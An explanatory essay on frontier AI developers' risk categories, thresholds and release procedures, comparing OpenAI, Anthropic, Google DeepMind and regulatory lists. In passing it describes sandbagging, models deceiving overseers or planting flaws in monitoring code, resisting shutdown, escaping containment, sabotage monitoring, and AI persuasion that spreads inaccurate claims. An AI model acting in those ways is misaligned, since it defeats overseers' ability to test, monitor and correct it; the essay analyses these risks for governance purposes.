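# Are frontier AI developers' risk categories a sufficient basis for release decisions?

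## What is a risk taxonomy, and how does it lead to a release decision?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could contribute to a few very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Each company publishes a fixed list of these categories of harm in advance, called its risk taxonomy. The list is part of a longer policy, the safety framework, which also contains the levels of ability that call for action and the rules for acting.

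Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three of those companies. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must add protections or hold the model back. The harms in question have mostly not happened yet, so developers cannot estimate risk from past records the way a nuclear engineer can from the failure rates of components. Their estimates are mostly qualitative.

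METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The promises were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

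### From category to decision

OpenAI's framework is a good example to follow from start to finish because the company spells out each step. The current version is version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the contents page of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still follows version 2's categories.

The path to a release decision starts with a risk category. OpenAI tracks three, including biological and chemical capability, which is how much a model speeds up research in those fields and opens it to more people. The same capability helps chemists find drugs, but OpenAI tracks it because it could lead to "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

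Nobody can test a whole category, so the staff narrow it to a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with an AI model, and by what steps. The main biological threat model involves a novice with a basic technical background and a known weapon. OpenAI worries that more such people could succeed, and that terrorist attacks would become more frequent.

The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives that novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards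 against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified what they would be.

The company then evaluates the model, using proxies because it cannot safely test the model with real terrorists. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It aims to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could do.

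Real results are less tidy than this sounds. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains these three results for the High level in biology:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test that 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience also took | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
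| 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored below the cutoff on one test and above it on another. Whether it passed the cutoff on the third depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. It fell short on all four of the current tests for the Critical level. There is no formula for deciding from such results whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, and OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

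If the finding is High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports it was for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, the next step is safeguards. These are any measures that lower the risk, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access, and security against theft. OpenAI plans for harm from two sources, malicious users and the model itself if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For malicious users, the company can argue that the model will not help them, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

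A developer usually relies on several layers of safeguards at once, and one layer can be weak without anyone outside the company noticing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused one class of dangerous request when the outer filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the public would probably have been protected even without the change, but with one less layer than in OpenAI's earlier models.

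Staff estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which also covers how the harm could still occur. The release depends much more on this estimate than on the capability threshold. A model can be far over the threshold and still be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on that basis in September 2026, after finding it Critical in cybersecurity, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework gives no number for "sufficiently". It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

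Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can accept any residual risk, and can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership and may review its decisions and call for reports; the board may reverse a decision.

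So everyone with a say in the release belongs to OpenAI or sits on its board. Outsiders contribute evidence when the company asks them to. The testers' position is also less settled than the framework suggests. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded this team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains.

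Other developers arrange the steps differently. Anthropic, for example, also publishes periodic risk reports that cover catastrophic risk from all its models together, on a schedule separate from any one release.

### Harms that other rules cover

The list of risk categories is a small part of what a developer does about safety. OpenAI handles political manipulation outside the Preparedness Framework, through its usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with its products, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also runs ordinary product-safety tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it tested how the model responds to users under 18, signs of self-harm and requests for help with violence, and reported the results separately from the biological tests in the system card. In 2023, OpenAI described the framework as one part of a larger effort that included work on bias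 and hallucination (a model's confident false statements).

A harm that is missing from the list may therefore still have a team working on it, but it has no threshold. OpenAI has promised in writing not to release a model rated High in biology until the safeguards are good enough, and the framework contains no comparable promise about self-harm or bias. If Astra had done worse than its predecessor with teenagers, OpenAI might well have delayed it, but the framework would not have required a delay.

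### Three meanings of "sufficient"

People who ask whether a list of risk categories is a sufficient basis for release decisions may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one can be useless for judging another.

One claim is that the list is complete, meaning it covers every hazard that should block a release. OpenAI does not make this claim. In 2023 it called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new categories. A single clear gap would refute the claim, but what counts as a gap depends on which harms justify holding back a model. Someone who thinks only mass death does will accept a shorter list than someone who would also hold a model back over smaller harms to millions of users.

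Another is that the findings are reliable, meaning that when staff conclude that a model is below a threshold or that a safeguard holds, they are right often enough for a company to act on it. The findings could be unreliable even if the list is complete. OpenAI is also cautious about this, treating any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get work out of it.

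The strongest claim is that passing is enough to justify release. For this to hold, the list of risks must be complete, the findings must be reliable, and somebody must judge that the remaining risk is worth taking. A person could trust every test result in a system card and still object to the company that profits from the release accepting that risk on everyone else's behalf.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often meet a similar demand with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a company works from a list of risks, its staff look for particular dangers, and the release goes ahead if they find none that their safeguards cannot contain. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company to show that the system is safe, so a danger that nobody considered is a gap in the argument. In September 2026,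 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the company's training runs and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

### Four kinds of failure

When something goes wrong, it helps to ask which part of the chain broke. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
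| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage failure | A hazard materialises that belongs to no category on the list | A chatbot persuades thousands of patients to stop taking their heart medicine, and the list has no category for health advice |
| Measurement failure | The hazard is on the list, but the tests misjudge it | Testers rate a model too weak to help a novice make a toxin, and a month later a student shows that it can |
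| Safeguard failure | The hazard is on the list and the tests are right, but the protection does not work as described | The company adds a filter for dangerous biology questions, and the filter misses them in Welsh |
| Timing failure | The harm arises before the release decision, or apart from it | Ten weeks before the release review, a model in training wipes a hospital's records through a connection that an engineer left open |

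Coverage failures cast doubt on whether the list is complete, and measurement failures cast doubt on whether the findings are reliable. A safeguard failure can also cast doubt on the findings if the company had tested the safeguard and vouched for it. Timing failures can happen even when the list is complete and every finding is correct.

Internal deployment matters more as developers make heavier use of their own models. It is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, and it can last for months. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only employees use, and it calls for some protections before release, such as security against theft. But for a model rated High in biology, the safeguards against misuse need to be ready only by external release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that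 the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework.

Real incidents will not always fit one row. If testers underrate a model's hacking ability and the model then breaks out of their test environment, that is both a measurement failure and a timing failure. The classification also depends on which company's list of risk categories applies. One company's tests should have predicted an event that nobody at another company may have had a duty to test for, because the second company's list lacks the relevant category.

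## Which risks are on the lists today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list biological and chemical weapons, as well as AI that automates AI research. They disagree about cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also each keep two lists that do not match, one they wrote for themselves and one for regulators, so a risk missing from a company's best-known document can still appear in another.

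### The developers' own lists

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, sorts risks into two groups. OpenAI tests new models in three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Only these three have High and Critical thresholds. Five "research" categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously, or that matter mainly because they would weaken its other protections:

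- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in a safety test than under real conditions, for instance by hiding an ability.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting flaws in the code that monitors the model.
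- The last category is nuclear and radiological weapons.

For each of these, OpenAI's framework gives a "potential response" instead of a threshold. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would either find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities. For long-range autonomy, it would require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.

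The revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had not replaced version 2 by November. OpenAI wants the revision to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. In late September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require during training.

Anthropic revises its list much more often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. It has four thresholds:

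- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
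- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the system, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research and development: the model can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

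None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy today covers cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or autonomous replication. The policy had a threshold for autonomous replication until October 2024, when Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had decided that the ability did not call for stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered.

Anthropic's thresholds also carry weaker commitments than OpenAI's Critical level, where development must halt. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security and safeguards that would stop even well-resourced attackers. For its own part, it promises to apply its existing protections, or stronger ones, to a wider range of uses. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations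 "unilaterally", because if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), still the newest version the company listed in July, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of machine-learning research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company acts. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind has so far defined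 two of these, one for CBRN weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to work out the details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight. If a model reaches either tier, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release, and at a Critical level it must support that judgement with a safety case.

The information on Meta and xAI is older, and either company may have changed its list since. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, dates Meta's framework to July 2025 and xAI's to August 2025. Meta began from catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), and its framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's had two broad categories,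 malicious use and loss of control. Neither company had a separate category for automated AI research.

### The lists for regulators

Companies can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four "systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their particular model could pose, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

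California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same definition because amendments brought it close to California's law.

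OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to satisfy these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the EU's four risks and uses a harm threshold based on California's. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the framework covered CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control. A later Anthropic description adds harmful manipulation.

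Both companies say that the two kinds of document serve different purposes. Anthropic wants its own policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and not to grow with "every obligation we face". It also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for things like threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas California's definition specifies a number of deaths. OpenAI likewise wants the freedom to use its own definitions, and to cover models regardless of the computing-power thresholds that the laws use to decide who must comply. When it published the compliance document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

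California's and OpenAI's definitions are far apart. If a model helped someone kill 200 people, California would call that catastrophic, but it would fall well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's financial threshold is also more than a hundred times higher than California's.

Still, a company could put both definitions in one document, and Google DeepMind appears to do roughly that. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed this and called the separation at the other two companies unnecessary. The separation probably also affects enforcement, though neither company gives this as a reason for it. OpenAI has named its compliance document as the framework that California's law obliges it to follow. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in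 the other, voluntary document, and so is probably harder to enforce.

The compliance documents are relevant to releases. In its document, OpenAI commits to withholding a model if the residual risk from any of the four risks is unacceptable. But most of the document's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word, and it covers internal use in only some cases.

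### The lists side by side

In this table, "full" means the risk has a working threshold or is included in the legal definition. "Research" means the company is still studying the risk or has only a provisional threshold.

| Risk | OpenAI's own list (v2) | Anthropic's own list (v3.4) | Google DeepMind's list (v3.1) | OpenAI's compliance list | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
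| Biological and chemical weapons | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Absent | Full | Research | Full | Full |
| Cyberattacks | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Full | Full, if the model acts without human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Full | Full | Full | Full, under loss of control | Under loss of control | Absent |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Research | Full | Full | Research | Full | Full |
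| Manipulation | Absent | Absent | Research | Research | Full | Absent |

Cyberattacks are the most striking gap. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking ability, although the company does not regard the risk as minor. Its compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, and in June 2026 it proposed a law that would make frontier developers test for offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). The law would also require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported, AI that automates its own development.

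OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a cyber category. OpenAI's includes a Critical level that halts development, while Google DeepMind's has a single level, for which it recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model. Google DeepMind expects defenders to automate too and society to adapt, and it doubts that the benefits of tighter security would outweigh the harm to innovation.

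Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation in its own framework, and it calls that threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable result. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. Its compliance document covers manipulation, as the EU requires, but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. This is convincing for influence campaigns, where the evidence is a pattern across many accounts that doesn't exist until people use the model. It is less convincing for a model that is unusually persuasive in a single conversation, because researchers can measure that before release by comparing people's beliefs before and after they talk to it.

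Misalignment is on every list in some form, but the companies differ on what should trigger action. Anthropic's threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it, so a model could cross the threshold months after release if employees come to rely on it and give it wider access. Google DeepMind looks for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model has them, the company periodically reassesses the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. OpenAI treats several kinds of misaligned behaviour as research categories, and its firm requirements on misalignment come mostly through its cybersecurity category. A model rated High for cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique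 of version 2, objected that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its supervisors might not trigger them, although OpenAI would still require a misalignment report if the model were High in another tracked category.

The developers also agree less closely on automated AI research than the table suggests. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra has reportedly reached this level. Anthropic's threshold is much higher and is met when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or when AI progress has dramatically accelerated. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's threshold while remaining far below Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements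 are correspondingly mild, since a High rating in self-improvement requires stronger security but no particular safeguards for release.

### What the thresholds leave to judgement

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is one of the more concrete thresholds. A model reaches it if it can use tools to produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

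Evaluators can test whether an exploit works, but they have to decide for themselves how many systems are "many", which ones are critical, and how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. The wording does not settle whether a model that breaks into twelve systems and fails on thirty meets the threshold. When OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra in September 2026, it used a plainer description: finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This summary does not mention critical systems or all severity levels, and a model could meet it even if a person guided some of the steps. OpenAI may have meant only to simplify, but a model could satisfy the summary without satisfying the original.

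Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is looser still. A model reaches it if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more attackers can do with generative AI than without it. The threshold does not quantify severe harm, and "sufficient" means only enough to cause it, so two careful evaluators could reach opposite findings from the same test results. The lower CBRN tier has a similar problem, because *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* separates it from the higher one only by whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and does not explain how to tell these apart in practice.

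Numerical thresholds are of limited help. For automated AI research, OpenAI's Critical level can apply when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasts for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of progress doubles. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

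To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to know how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI, and it must find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. In July 2026 it revised the threshold to exclude cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down and overall progress stays constant. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue in such cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

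## How do developers choose the categories, and is a short list justified?

The lists differ partly because the companies choose categories in different ways. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet all five of its criteria. Anthropic ranks risks and concentrates on the highest-ranked ones. Both companies have three or four categories and defend the small number as deliberate.

### The selection rules

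OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or borrow tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
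- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI based its criteria for choosing categories partly on Meta's framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's criteria as plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is not on that list, so OpenAI appears to have added it. The Frontier Model Forum has similar criteria, also without measurability: the model makes the risk worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely.

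Anthropic explains how it sets its priorities in an appendix to its February *Risk Report* (2026). It looks for threats that combine high likelihood with high damage, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It gives more weight to threats with few early warning signs, and to threats where preparing for one would also help it prepare for others.

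The ranking is based on expected damage, which is the sum of each harm's probability times its size. Anthropic sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons informally. For example, sabotage by an AI has no historical record to check, so Anthropic compared it with the catastrophes it could lead to. If sabotage made such a catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe.

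### The case for a short list

Anthropic argues that it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin". The sabotage chapter of its own report shows how much work one risk can take. It runs to 45 pages and covers eight ways a model could commit sabotage, such as planting flaws in code or distorting a government's decisions. To catch sabotage inside the company, Anthropic has a supervising model check at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produces for more than 90% of employees. In tests, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios. No company could do this much work on forty hazards before every release, and one that tried would probably assess each hazard with just a questionnaire.

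Some of the work developers do on listed risks also protects against unlisted ones. OpenAI requires the same standard of security for models rated High in any of its three categories. Security that stops someone from stealing a model to build a bioweapon also stops them from stealing it to commit fraud. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "often partially generalizable".

Developers still work on lesser harms under other policies. At Anthropic, this work includes child safety, political bias, self-harm, users' delusions and the effects of AI on jobs.

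The most persuasive argument for a short list is that some harms cannot be fixed after release. A company can learn from complaints that its chatbot gives bad tax advice and correct it, but if a model helps someone release a new virus, correcting the model a week later is useless. Holding back a model also deprives people of the same abilities for finding drugs and repairing software, so it makes sense to reserve the power to block a release for irreversible harms. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments generally agree that extreme risks of this kind matter, whereas views of other AI harms vary more between cultures. A company can set a fixed threshold for help with nerve gas without taking a political side, which is much harder to do for biased answers about immigration.

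### What the rules leave out

The measurability rule makes sense because, without a test, nobody can check whether a company is keeping to a threshold. But a company's ability to test for a danger is a poor guide to how large the danger is.

For example, OpenAI gave two kinds of reason for moving nuclear weapons to its research categories in 2025. One was that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get, so the risk may be small. The other was that the essential knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. That is only a reason to think OpenAI is the wrong organisation to measure the risk. OpenAI promised to consult the US government and trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, but it no longer has a threshold for nuclear ability that would hold up a release.

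Sandbagging, another of the research categories, is an even more awkward case, because it involves a model hiding an ability during tests. The better a model is at this, the harder sandbagging is to measure, which weakens the case for tracking it under OpenAI's rules.

Testing the model alone would miss some harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which do not show up in a model's performance. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built the model into their products. A model that sorts text well might pass every safety test and then wrongly cut off benefits to thousands of families when used in a welfare agency's software.

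The fifth criterion, on irreversibility, excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable, but a fixable harm can go on for years before anyone fixes it. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and each year it leads one in 100,000 of them to grave injury. That is 5,000 people a year, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the injuries happen one at a time in different places, and the company could correct the model at any time, so it could reasonably conclude that the criterion excludes them.

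Anthropic's version of the rule handles this case better because it depends on whether warning signs would appear in time. If the injuries look like ordinary accidents, the signs may not appear for a long time, so the threat should rank higher even though a remedy exists.

### An example with invented numbers

Selection rules matter less if the risks left off the list are small in total. Suppose a company estimates the listed risks for a model's first year after release, with all safeguards in place. The unlisted hazards are real, but the company has not looked for them and does not know how large their risks are.

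| Hazard | On the list? | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Automated research that escapes control | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| Ten other hazards | No | 1 in 1,000 each | 20,000 each | 200 in all |

Total expected harm is the sum of probability times harm over the listed risks, plus the same sum over the unlisted ones:

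total = Σ(listed) p × h + Σ(unlisted) p × h = 20 + 200 = 220

Suppose a company has decided that a model's benefits would justify at most 100 expected deaths. It adds up the listed risks, gets 20, and releases the model. The unlisted risks add another 200, so the true total is 220. If the company had spent another year halving every listed risk, the total would have fallen only to 210.

The company can justify the release without naming every hazard, but it has to show that the unlisted ones add up to no more than 80 expected deaths. This is difficult, because even a good safety record is weak evidence. If 40 similar models had each been in use for a year without a particular kind of disaster, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 7% a year. For a disaster that kills 20,000 people, that could still mean up to about 1,400 expected deaths. The new model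 is also likely to be more capable than the 40 old ones, so their record may understate its risk.

Safeguards that also reduce unlisted risks would help. If they halved the unlisted total, the overall figure would drop substantially, to 120, but would still be too high.

A defender of short lists can fairly object that these numbers were chosen to make the listed risk look small. If the pathogen could kill 100 million people, its expected toll would be 1,000, and the unlisted hazards would look minor beside it. Anthropic ranks risks by expected damage to find ones like this. If listed risks always made up most of the total, a low figure for them would mean a low figure overall. But the company's safeguards are aimed mainly at the listed risks, so a risk that dominated the total before the safeguards may be a small part of what remains. The ranking that justified the list therefore cannot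 by itself justify the release.

Developers use the listed risks to draw conclusions about their work as a whole. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its four priority risks between "very low" and "low" and, with this in mind, judged that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The judgement may be right, but it depends on the unlisted risks being small as well.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection at length in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the essay for a series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to end in disaster by default, but the views in it are only their own. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield with a detector. A careful walker avoids the mines the detector finds and improves the detector, but also takes precautions against the mines it misses. They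 think developers make a fair attempt to avoid known hazards but largely neglect the ones they cannot detect. They want companies to estimate total risk, including from hazards nobody has thought of, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits.

Collman and colleagues found one promise that would have limited which risks a developer could leave out. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not leaving out any threat model with "a substantial amount of risk". Yet the same policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They would not accept ignorance as a reason, and they are surely right, because a poorly understood risk could be large.

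Their demand for published probabilities is harder to meet. An estimate of the danger from unimagined hazards could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to guess low. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess gives outsiders something to dispute. That seems true of the listed risks, where outsiders can check the reasoning step by step, but there may be almost nothing to check in an estimate for unimagined hazards.

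### Persuasion as a test case

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for labelling where content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, also mentions the company's investigations of influence operations.

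Much better evidence arrived soon afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular view on one of 707 issues. They measured its effect against a control group that had no such conversation.

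In the final experiment, the leading models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The experiments also compared what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Gain, in percentage points |
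| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.43 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of the same size | 3.50 |

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the version of the study published in *Science*, reports that instructions to use more information cut the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims from 78% to 62%. When every technique was tuned for maximum persuasion, opinions shifted by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims made in that setting were inaccurate.

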